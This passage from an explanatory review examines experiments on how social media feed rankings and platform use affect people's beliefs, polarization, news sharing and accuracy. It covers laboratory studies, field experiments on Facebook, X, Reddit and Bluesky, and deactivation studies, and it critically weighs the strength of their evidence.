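In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) built a feed of this kind in two stages. In the first, about 500 Americans read 72 short posts on six topics and upvoted, downvoted or passed on each one. The posts paraphrased real ones, and each argued for or against a claim, such as that religion has been good for humanity. People upvoted 57% of the posts that agreed with them and 24% of those that didn't. Toxic posts attracted more votes in total.

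In the second stage, about 1,000 new people, half of them liberal and half conservative, stated their belief on each topic from 0 to 100. They then read three posts about it and stated their belief again. One of five rules picked each person's posts:

- **Random:** any three posts on the topic.
- **Engagement:** the posts with the most votes, up or down.
- **Personalised engagement:** for liberals, the posts that liberals had upvoted most, and for conservatives, the posts that conservatives had upvoted most.
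- **Bridging:** the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- **Intelligence-based:** the posts that the other side had upvoted and the reader's own side had tended to pass over, in the hope of showing people inconvenient facts.

For the three topics that were matters of opinion, the researchers measured whether people's beliefs moved closer together. The other three were forecasts: that July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, that the S&P 500 share index would be lower at the end of July than at the end of January, and that Joe Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of July. Participants answered by the end of June, and only the first forecast came true. If someone's belief in a record July rose from 60 to 70 out of 100, her squared error fell from 40² = 1,600 to 30² = 900.

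Of the five feeds, the personalised engagement feed scored lowest on both agreement and accuracy. Yet the people who saw it gave its posts the most upvotes and rated them 0.30 to 0.71 SD more insightful than the other groups rated theirs. A platform that chose a feed by asking users whether the posts were insightful would therefore have chosen this one.

To compare the rules, the researchers drew 10,000 random groups of 100 people from those who had seen each kind of feed. They calculated how often a group under one rule did better than a group under another. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

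| Compared with | Bridging brought more agreement | Intelligence-based made individuals more accurate | Intelligence-based made the group's average more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 80% | 67% |
| Engagement | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 72% | 60% |
| Bridging | – | 59% | 57% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Bridging did better than personalised engagement but worse than picking posts at random. Intelligence-based ranking usually did worse than plain engagement, even though readers rated the plain engagement feed the least civil of the five. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, Burton says that the intelligence-based rule improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking. In the 2024 results, it did so only against personalised engagement ranking. The problem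 therefore seems to come more from showing people what their own side likes than from counting votes.

The percentages also make the effects look larger than they were for any one reader, because each rule had about 200 readers and the averages of groups of 100 drawn from them vary about 14 times less than individual results. Burton and colleagues convert the 72% in the table to an effect of 0.82 SD between groups, which is roughly 0.06 SD between individuals. With 200 people per rule, chance could easily produce an average gap that small. The researchers reported no significance tests for these comparisons, because they could have made any difference look significant by drawing more groups.

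Effects on single topics may have been larger. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), which announced a new version of the paper, stresses that the effects varied greatly by topic. But three forecasts are a weak test of accuracy. Two of the three events didn't happen, so a feed that made people doubt every forecast would have scored well. A careful reader could also have made a sensible forecast in June about July and been wrong.

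### Letting readers' clicks set the order

Burton and colleagues fixed each feed in advance, but on a real platform each reader's clicks help determine what the next reader sees. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues studied this feedback with a mathematical model and two experiments in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). Participants saw ten news articles about the same event, each labelled left, centre or right, and had to click on one. They then said whether they would like or share it.

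In the first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order. Moving an article up one place raised its chance of a click by about 9%, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to get a click as the tenth. People favoured articles that matched their own politics. People on the far left and far right said they would like or share about half the articles they opened, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

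In the model, these habits could push extreme articles up the list. Suppose each click earns an article 1 point, and each like or share earns it another 100. If 20 moderates open a centrist article and 6 of them like it, it gets 620 points. If 14 people with extreme views open another article and 7 of them like it, that article gets 714 points. It now ranks higher despite having fewer readers, and its higher position will lead some moderates to open it.

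The second experiment tested this on 1,534 people, using lists that changed as participants clicked. Under the neutral rule, everyone shared one list and only clicks counted. Under the other rule, likes and shares earned the extra 100 points, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each had their own list. This rule increased clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side by about 20% among both left- and right-leaning readers, while their clicks on centrist articles fell by 15% to 20%. On the right-leaning readers' list, articles from far-right outlets rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2. Centrist readers' choices hardly changed.

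The two rules differed in both personalisation and the reward for likes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In simulations, personalisation did more to drive the two sides apart, which fits Burton and colleagues' results. The statistical evidence is also weaker than one might expect from 1,534 participants, because everyone who used a list affected what later readers of that list saw, and there were only three lists for each topic under each rule.

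D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people read but did not test whether it changed their opinions. Another laboratory study, reported in PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, found that people who learned from material an algorithm had selected for them overestimated how much they knew. They assumed they had seen a representative sample. The task was deliberately artificial, to exclude people's existing beliefs, so we don't know whether news feeds have the same effect.

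### Does thinking about sharing impair judgement?

Before Ziv Epstein led the study of values on X, he, Sirlin and colleagues (2023) tested in *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment* whether merely considering sharing a headline makes people worse at judging whether it is true. According to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*, they showed true and false headlines about politics and Covid-19 to 3,157 Americans who used Twitter or Facebook. Some participants only judged accuracy. Others also said whether they would share each headline, either before or after judging it.

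People who answered the sharing question first were 35% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Those who answered it second were 18% worse, perhaps because they were still thinking about sharing when they reached the next headline. These percentages are relative, so a discernment score of 40 points would fall to 26 in the first group and about 33 in the second.

The results fitted distraction better than a desire for consistency, which might lead someone who has just said she would share a headline to call it true to avoid looking careless. When asked about sharing, people became more likely to believe false headlines and less likely to believe true ones. In *Social media*, a commentary on the study, Reyna (2023) points out that people still have the underlying ability to tell true headlines from false ones, because they do better when nobody asks them about sharing.

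This experiment is direct evidence that an ordinary social media activity can impair judgement, at least briefly. The damage could last if people form a belief while distracted and never reconsider it, but finding out would require testing them again later. Participants had to consider sharing one headline after another, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can ignore the share button.

If people share false news because they aren't thinking about accuracy, reminding them of it should help. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, found that people were far worse at separating true from false claims when choosing what to share than when judging accuracy. A later analysis of many experiments, *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, found that reminders improved discernment in sharing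 by 3.8 points on a 100-point scale of willingness to share. This was a 72% improvement because discernment started at only 5.3 points.

### Habitual sharers

Anderson and Wood had found in their research on habitual posting that likes matter little to frequent users, and they suspected the same of reminders. *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) reports four experiments in which people chose which of 16 headlines to share. Participants also rated how automatic their news sharing on Facebook was.

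In the experiments that included false headlines and measured existing habits, the 15% of people with the strongest habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false headlines shared. They also shared more true headlines, and more headlines that clashed with their own politics. So the figure partly reflects how much they share overall, and doesn't by itself show that they are worse at choosing what to share.

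Whether habitual sharers are less discerning depends on the measure. In the second experiment, with 839 people, the researchers estimated that strongly habitual sharers would share 42% of true headlines and 26% of false ones, a gap of 16 points. The estimates for people with weak habits were 13% and 3%, a gap of 10 points. Judged by the gap, the habitual sharers were more discerning. Ceylan and colleagues compared odds instead. The odds of sharing a true headline were about four times those of sharing a false one for people with weak habits, but only twice for people with strong habits.

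Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, a 2025 review by a team that repeats psychology experiments, found so many problems with this second experiment that the team decided not to repeat it. The percentages were predictions from a statistical model, and some were far from what participants had done. The "weak habit" group had a score of 0.87 on a scale that started at 1, so no participant could have been in it.

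The study also didn't screen out careless participants. Someone clicking at random would score about 4 on the habit scale, well above the average of 2.26, and would share true and false headlines equally often. In the analysis, that person would look like a habitual sharer with poor judgement.

The reviewers also rejected the claim that thinking about accuracy doesn't deter habitual sharers. Judging accuracy first had reduced average sharing of false headlines from 13% to 9%, and the data didn't show that it worked less well on habitual sharers. Ceylan and colleagues replied that they had replicated their results many times, including with checks for careless answers, and that the predictions barely change if the weak-habit score is set to 1.

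The fourth experiment is more convincing because it randomly assigned participants to different rewards. The reviewers also found fewer problems with it, though they looked at it only briefly. Its 601 participants practised on 80 headlines. One group earned points for sharing true headlines and not sharing false ones, a second earned points for doing the opposite, and a third got no feedback. Everyone then chose which of 16 new headlines to share, this time without rewards.

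| Practice rewarded | True headlines shared | False headlines shared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 24% | 42 points |
| Nothing | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Misinformation | 54% | 33% | 21 points |

People who had practised with rewards for accuracy shared many more true headlines than the group without rewards, but no fewer false ones. Those who had practised with rewards for misinformation shared more of both, and the gap between true and false was no smaller. The experiment shows that rewarding accuracy can improve what people share, but not that rewarding misinformation makes them less discerning.

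Ceylan and colleagues attribute the result to a new habit, since all the groups said they cared equally about accuracy. But the test came straight after the practice. Each reward also told participants whether a headline was true, so they may have got better at recognising true news instead.

### Replacing likes with trust

A platform that rewarded accuracy in this way would first need a way to identify true posts. Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread*, tried leaving that judgement to other users. In the first of six experiments, 106 people reacted to 100 posts from a fact-checking site, half of them true, using buttons for "like", "dislike", "trust" and "distrust". The share of posts they marked "trust" was 10 percentage points higher for true posts than for false ones, compared with 6 points for "like". The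 share they marked "distrust" was 16 points higher for false posts than for true ones, compared with 3 points for "dislike".

In the second experiment, 288 other people chose which of these posts to share. After each share, some saw how many people had trusted or distrusted the post, and others saw likes or dislikes. The researchers had taken these reactions from the first experiment, but participants thought they were live. Sharing discernment was 18 points among people who saw trust or distrust counts, 8.5 among those who saw likes or dislikes, and 8.4 among those who saw no reactions. A third experiment, with 391 people, showed some participants both trust and distrust counts and others both likes and dislikes. Discernment was 10 points with trust and distrust, 4 with likes and dislikes, and 1 with no reactions.

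Likes and dislikes did no measurable harm in either experiment, since people who saw them were at least as discerning as people who saw no reactions. On this evidence, the case against likes is that they miss an opportunity to reward accuracy. Switching to trust and distrust counts would not necessarily reduce a platform's activity, because people who saw those counts shared as much as the others in the second experiment and more in the third.

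Globig and colleagues also asked people at the end to rate the posts' accuracy from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, the average error was 47 points for people who had seen trust or distrust counts and 51 for those who had seen likes or dislikes. Answering 50 every time would have given an error of 50, so neither group did well. The trust buttons made beliefs more accurate in three of the four experiments that tested this, but not in the largest.

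A low trust count is itself evidence about a post, so people may have learned which posts to doubt without getting better at judging new ones. The buttons might also work less well on a real platform, where partisans could press "distrust" on anything that hurts their side.

### Sharing a claim and believing it

Most of these experiments recorded what people said they would share. A study in sub-Saharan Africa, *Who shares fake news on social media?*, compared what people said with what they did. After reading a false article about vaccines and infertility, 52% of participants said they would share it on Facebook. They got the chance to do so immediately, and only 14% did.

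Even real sharing doesn't reliably show what people believe. *No one is immune to misinformation*, a survey of subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, asked people why they had shared claims they were unsure about. About 38% wanted a second opinion, 37% found the claim interesting and 12% found it entertaining. Posting a rumour to ask whether it is true is a sensible response to uncertainty. Other people knowingly spread falsehoods because they expect social rewards, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. In both cases, the post may mislead readers, who can't see why it was shared, without making the sharer's own beliefs less accurate.

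The experiments that did measure belief put people in an unusual situation. Burton and colleagues' participants read three posts on a topic and answered at once, before they could forget the posts or hear a reply from a friend. That could make the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary life, or hide one that takes months of repetition to build up. Participants who were paid to finish also had a reason to read posts that would have made them close a real app. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of the researchers, told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that a better algorithm is of little use "if users just leave the platform".

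Outside the laboratory, *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* found no meaningful link between how much Americans used social media and how well they told true claims about politics and health from false ones. This held even among people who called social media an important source of information. The study didn't randomly assign people to use social media more or less, so heavy users could have been better informed to begin with, which would hide a harmful effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Tucker, Willer and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by changing the real feeds of randomly chosen users for six months, and it found no effect on news knowledge.

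## Field experiments that change a live feed

In a field experiment, researchers change the feeds in some users' own accounts for weeks or months, then compare those users with others whose feeds stayed the same. Participants keep their friends, habits and reasons for opening the app, which a simulated feed can't reproduce. They also spend most of the day doing other things, so any effect on their opinions is likely to be small, and detecting it takes thousands of participants. The largest field experiments began in 2020, when Meta let outside academics alter its users' feeds. Later teams have mostly tried to test what earlier ones could not.

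### Three changes to Meta's feeds in 2020

Meta's staff and the academics ran three experiments around the November 2020 US presidential election, each lasting about three months. One, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

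People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The chronological feed didn't significantly change their affective polarization, how far apart the two sides stood on the issues, or how much people knew about politics. But the team had predicted that people with a chronological feed would know less about the campaign, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

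A second experiment removed most reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a newsletter from a University of North Carolina research centre. Facebook's own researchers had found that misinformation was unusually common among reshares. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that content from untrustworthy sources, which normally made up 2.6% of the feed, fell by about 31%. But political news fell by more than half, and participants ended up knowing less about the news. Their polarization didn't change.

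The third experiment tested the echo chamber idea, that people become more extreme because they hear only from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first described ordinary feeds. In the summer of 2020, the median American user got 50% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 15% from the other side. About one user in five got more than three quarters from their own side.

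For some of the 23,377 participants, Facebook moved everything from like-minded sources down the feed. On a typical day these people saw 92 like-minded posts, compared with 143 in the group whose feeds stayed the same. Posts from the other side replaced less than half of the missing posts, and posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced the rest. People spent about as much time on Facebook as before. When they saw a like-minded post, they were more likely to like it or comment on it.

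Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and they could rule out an effect larger than 0.12 SD on any of the eight. They also estimated 272 effects in particular kinds of people, such as those with strong views or little digital experience, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

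One reason may be that the change removed very little politics. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw, or about 18 posts in a feed of 267 a day. About ten of those would come from the user's own side, so cutting them by a third removes three or four posts a day. Users can also encounter politics on television and in conversations with friends.

The chronological feed experiment has a different weakness, which is that it changed several things at once. Seeing more untrustworthy content might worsen people's attitudes while seeing less incivility improves them, and the two effects could cancel out.

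### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Nyhan and colleagues explain that the academics had the final say on the analysis, took no money from Meta and had an agreement that the company couldn't block publication. But these terms didn't stop Meta from changing its platform during the experiments.

In early November 2020, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, called "break glass" measures, to push down untrustworthy news about the election. Chhandak Bagchi, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and his colleagues noticed that the chronological-feed experiment was running at the same time, University College Dublin reports. They estimated that the measures cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to Courthouse News.

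The emergency measures changed the algorithm that the chronological feed was being compared with. Suppose Facebook's usual algorithm shows someone ten untrustworthy posts a week, and the measures reduce that to 7.6. A chronological feed with nine such posts would show more than the algorithm did during the experiment, but fewer than it does in an ordinary month. The finding that a chronological feed exposes people to more untrustworthy content may therefore not hold in normal times.

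The criticism weakens the findings about attitudes less, because it would overturn them only if a difference of this size in misinformation changed what people think. In the experiment on like-minded sources, participants saw 28% less content from sources that Facebook had repeatedly caught posting misinformation, but they believed false claims as much as the comparison group did. Such sources supplied less than 1% of what people saw to begin with, so the 28% cut removed less than one post a day.

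Still, the emergency measures took effect just before the post-election surveys, so the experiments compared each new feed with an unusually clean version of Facebook's ranking. The experiments also took the algorithm away from people, most of whom had used it for years, so they couldn't show what happens when someone gets it for the first time.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's help. At the start, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks, so they could test the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithm. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

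Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21). Of those who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The shift in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

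Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching it off barely changed the same opinions (0.02 SD, well within the range of chance). Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization.

News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but 11% of those in the ranked feeds. Political activists wrote a larger share of the ranked feeds, 27% compared with 22%. The ranked feeds also had a larger share of conservative posts, 17% compared with 15%, while the share of liberal posts was one percentage point higher.

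Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect and switching it off did not. Suppose Marcus has always used the chronological feed. When he is switched to the ranked feed, it shows him posts by a conservative activist he had never heard of, and he likes them and follows her. If he goes back to the chronological feed, he will still see her posts, because that feed shows everyone he follows. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years has already followed accounts in this way, and still follows them after the algorithm is switched off.

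The data fit this explanation. About 12% of the people who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had been using the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People who switched the algorithm off did not change whom they followed in this way.

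However, the positive result comes from far fewer people than the headline figure of 4,965. Only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, and the researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of them. The gap between 8% and 12% amounts to about ten people. The evidence about what chronological feeds would contain is even more limited, because only 599 participants, including those who had started on the ranked feed, ran the browser extension that recorded this content.

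The people who had chosen a chronological feed were also slightly older, more educated and keener on news than everyone else. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but the researchers accept that a trait they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry.

If the explanation is right, the Facebook experiments may have missed an effect on opinion that had already happened. They may also have missed a shift shared by both sides, because Nyhan and colleagues scored people's views by how closely they matched their own side's. If everyone had moved slightly to the right, conservatives would have scored higher and liberals lower, and the changes would have tended to cancel out. But newly followed accounts can't explain why the Facebook experiments found no effect on affective polarization, because switching on the algorithm on X didn't change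 it either.

A move to the right, like a move to the left, isn't by itself a loss of accuracy. The participants may have met good arguments they hadn't heard before, or they may have been reading activists instead of reporters. Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong, so their results fit either explanation.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching between X's two feeds changes the authors, topics and tone all at once. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reranked one kind of post and left the rest of the feed alone. They hypothesized that feeds cause affective polarization specifically by showing people polarizing content. If so, a chronological feed is an imprecise tool, because it removes some polarizing posts and adds others.

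Researchers built a browser extension that used a language model to read posts on X before the user saw them. It picked out posts that called for political violence, attacked democratic norms or showed extreme hostility to the other party, according to TechRepublic's *New Algorithmic Tool Shows Social Media Polarization Isn’t Inevitable*. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that 1,256 Democrats and Republicans took part in the summer of 2024, in the weeks after Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race and an attempt to assassinate Trump.

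After ten days, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more of them felt cooler by a similar amount. Both groups' anger and sadness changed too, but the effects did not last beyond the experiment. Participants opened X about as often as before.

This was the first of these experiments to change affective polarization, which suggests that the earlier ones failed partly because they changed the wrong part of the feed. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues had only reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources, and they worried that increasing it might have a larger effect. For hostile posts on X, at least, increasing and reducing exposure had effects of about the same size.

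The effect was small, though. Someone who had rated the other party at 30 would now rate it at 32. Ten days is also too short to tell whether the effect would fade as people got used to the new feed.

### Five rankers over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge kept new rankings in place for much longer, and on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. Jonathan Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking algorithms that might reduce political hostility, then tested three of the entries and two designs of their own. Each participant installed a browser extension that altered their feeds. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' usual ranking.

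Two of the five rankers only changed the order of posts. One moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and the other also moved down posts with insults or moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that broke political stereotypes, for instance by showing a liberal taking a conservative position. The fifth added stories from 95 credible news outlets with varied politics, so that news made up as much as 15% of the feed.

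Taken together, the rankers reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. In the United States, that gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. The gap shrank partly because people felt warmer towards the other party and partly because they felt cooler towards their own.

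If the rankers had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The evidence is weaker than if the researchers had tested only this outcome, because testing several made a chance finding more likely. But the estimates for all five rankers pointed in the same direction, and two were significant on their own: the one that also moved insults down the feed (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD).

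The effect was similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues had found in ten days, so it doesn't seem to have grown much or faded over six months. The comparison is rough because the two experiments changed different posts. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so the experiment didn't change what participants saw on their phones, where people do most of their social media browsing.

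With the rankers, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. X had apparently not tuned its ranking perfectly to hold attention, since any change to a perfectly tuned ranking would have reduced the time people spent there. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media (0.038 SD), mainly because of the ranker that added news and the one that broke stereotypes. The researchers suggest that news can be depressing, that people dislike having their preconceptions challenged, and that the new posts may have pushed out ones people valued.

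The experiment found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. It also found no effect on news knowledge, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. To test knowledge, the researchers had participants mark five recent headlines as true, false or unsure, after altering two of them to make them false. Five headlines give only a rough measure of one person's knowledge. Averaging over many people helps, but with only 3,739 participants completing the final survey, the experiment could still have missed a small gain.

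### What Bluesky users believed about their network

Researchers outside X or Meta can alter a feed after the platform has ranked it, but they don't know everything the platform's algorithm did. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms. William Brady, who had studied how likes teach people to express outrage on Twitter, used Bluesky to test engagement-based ranking with his own algorithms.

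Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which Brady's team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X and Meta do, and one was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users and of people who post constantly.

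The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The earlier audits of Twitter had found the same tendency, but in this experiment the researchers had written the algorithm and knew what it was selecting for.

The researchers also asked participants each week what they thought other people in their network believed. Participants with the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party than those with the chronological feed did. They overestimated this hostility, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from Northwestern's business school. They had apparently treated an unrepresentative selection of posts as a fair sample of their network, much as the lottery buyers did when they saw only the best results.

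This is one of the few findings from a live feed that counts as undermining reasoning, because the ranking made people's beliefs about others' feelings less accurate. That could matter outside the app, since someone who wrongly thinks all her friends despise the other party may keep a milder opinion to herself.

Participants with the engagement feed were also worse at judging how acceptable their network found toxic political posts. Northwestern's two accounts differ on the direction of the error. In the press release, Brady says users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, meaning they thought their network was more tolerant than it was. Kellogg Insight reports that they thought it was less tolerant. The second version is more likely to be right because Brady goes on to explain it, saying that toxic posts tend to attract angry replies and that a reader who sees a lot of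 fighting may conclude that people disapprove.

That would also fit the researchers' surprise, since earlier work had pointed the other way. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments in which 7,295 people used a simulated feed. Engagement-based ranking led participants to think that moral and emotional political posts were more normal than they were. Participants in a simulated network may not get the pushback they would get in a real one. The difference in results is a reason not to assume that people simply absorb the tone of their feed.

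The third feed made participants' judgements about toxic posts more accurate than the engagement feed did, and after the election participants said they enjoyed Bluesky more with it. None of the feeds significantly changed what participants posted, liked or shared. Brady concluded that engagement ranking "shapes the informational environment more reliably than it shapes individual actions". Bluesky's users lean left, so the same ranking might lead people on a more mixed network to make different mistakes.

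### The experiments compared

| Platform | Change | Length | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Chronological feed | 3 months | Polarization and political knowledge | None detected |
| Facebook | No reshares | 3 months | News knowledge | Fell |
| | | | Polarization | None detected |
| Facebook | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | Eight attitudes, including belief in false claims | None detected; more than 0.12 SD ruled out |
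| X | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Opinions on policy and news | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| | | | Affective polarization | None detected |
| X | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | Opinions and affective polarization | None detected |
| X | Hostile posts moved down or up | 10 days | Warmth towards the other party | About 2 points in 100 warmer or cooler |
| Facebook, X and Reddit | Five new rankers | 6 months | Affective polarization | Fell by 0.027 SD |
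| | | | News knowledge | None detected |
| Bluesky | Engagement ranking instead of a chronological feed | 8 weeks | Beliefs about the network's hostility and norms | Less accurate |

Most of the outcomes are opinions or feelings, but five of the experiments included questions with right answers. The chronological feed, the cut in like-minded sources and the five rankers made no measurable difference to accuracy. Engagement ranking on Bluesky made people less accurate about their network, but removing reshares, a feature that raises engagement, left people on Facebook knowing less.

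A news quiz is a limited test of reasoning because it mainly measures which stories reached someone. A woman who sees fifty headlines a day may do well on it and still believe a rumour because her friends repeat it. None of these researchers reported testing whether people's confidence matched their accuracy, or how people responded to new evidence. They could have done both in the surveys they were already running. For example, they could have told half of the participants about a large, careful study and the other half about a single anecdote, then checked whether the first group changed their minds more. If a feed undermines reasoning, its users should respond less to this difference in the strength of the evidence.

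General questions about attitudes may also miss early signs of harm. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* describes an internal Facebook study, larger than the 2020 experiments, in which big changes to the algorithm had no effect on broad measures of well-being. Its researchers recommended asking people about specific experiences with content instead. On this view, a person may not change her overall opinion of Republicans after an unpleasant month on Facebook, but she can report that she saw more abuse. Such questions are better at detecting a change in the feed, but not at showing that it affected anyone's judgement.

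### What changing one person's feed leaves out

In all of these experiments, researchers changed individual users' feeds while nearly everyone those users read kept the usual ranking. If a platform changed its algorithm for everyone, the change would also affect the people who write posts and the friends who share them.

Suppose that a new ranking directly makes each reader 1 point less hostile, and that whenever her friends become a point less hostile, she softens by a further 0.3 points because of what they post. If everyone got the new ranking, the total effect would be:

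1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.4 points

An experiment on scattered individuals would measure only the first point. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger on a real platform than in their experiment, because less polarized people tend to like and share posts that are less polarizing. But on Bluesky, people with different feeds posted, liked and shared in much the same way. If that is typical, the 0.3 in this example should be close to zero, at least over two months.

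The effect on authors could be larger, because some of them write for a living. The Polish party whose posts turned more negative after Facebook's 2018 change may be an example. In an experiment, both groups see posts written to suit the existing algorithm, so comparing the groups can't show this influence, however strong it is. Authors also had no reason to change their style for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, since its participants were a tiny part of their audience. To measure this effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language and keep it the same in similar places.

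Years of earlier use are even harder to reproduce. Nyhan and colleagues say they can't rule out effects that built up before their experiment began. They found no sign that the results differed between people who had joined Facebook recently and those who had joined long ago. That is some evidence against a slow build-up, but if years of use had influenced people, removing like-minded posts for three months might not undo it.

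The X users who had been using the chronological feed are the closest this research comes to studying newcomers, and they were the ones whose opinions changed. But they were not new to the platform and may have tried the algorithm before. A better test would assign new users to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed from their first day and follow them for several years. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who leave a platform lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm, which may be why experiments that pay people to leave have found some political effects.

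## Experiments that take the platform away or limit its use

Researchers who rerank a feed leave people with the same app, friends and notifications. Others have paid users to give up a platform or spend less time on it. These experiments measure the combined effect of everything the product does, including the news it carries and the hours it takes up, so they can't show which part caused a change. The results also depend on what people do instead, such as reading a newspaper or using Instagram after leaving Facebook.

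### Four weeks without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. About 2,900 people took part, and those who deactivated gained roughly an hour a day. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about recent news.

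They also became less polarized. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' positions on political issues shrank by 0.10 SD. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, which could be chance. The loss of knowledge and the narrower gap may be connected, because people who follow the news less closely may be slower to pick up their party's line. If so, the narrower gap isn't a sign of better reasoning.

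After the payments stopped, people who had left Facebook continued to use it much less, and they wanted less money to give it up again. Perhaps a habit had faded, or perhaps they had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook and therefore how much it was worth to them.

### Leaving before the 2020 election

The collaboration between Meta and outside academics that altered feeds in 2020 also ran a much larger deactivation experiment, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. The comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Some people logged in anyway, so the researchers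 estimated the effect of staying off completely on people the payment persuaded to leave. Their figures are therefore about a fifth larger than the intention-to-treat effects.

Leaving Facebook lowered people's scores by 0.098 standard deviations on a quiz that asked them to tell real news events from plausible invented ones. That is a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. Those who had left were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap Michigan's governor, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court.

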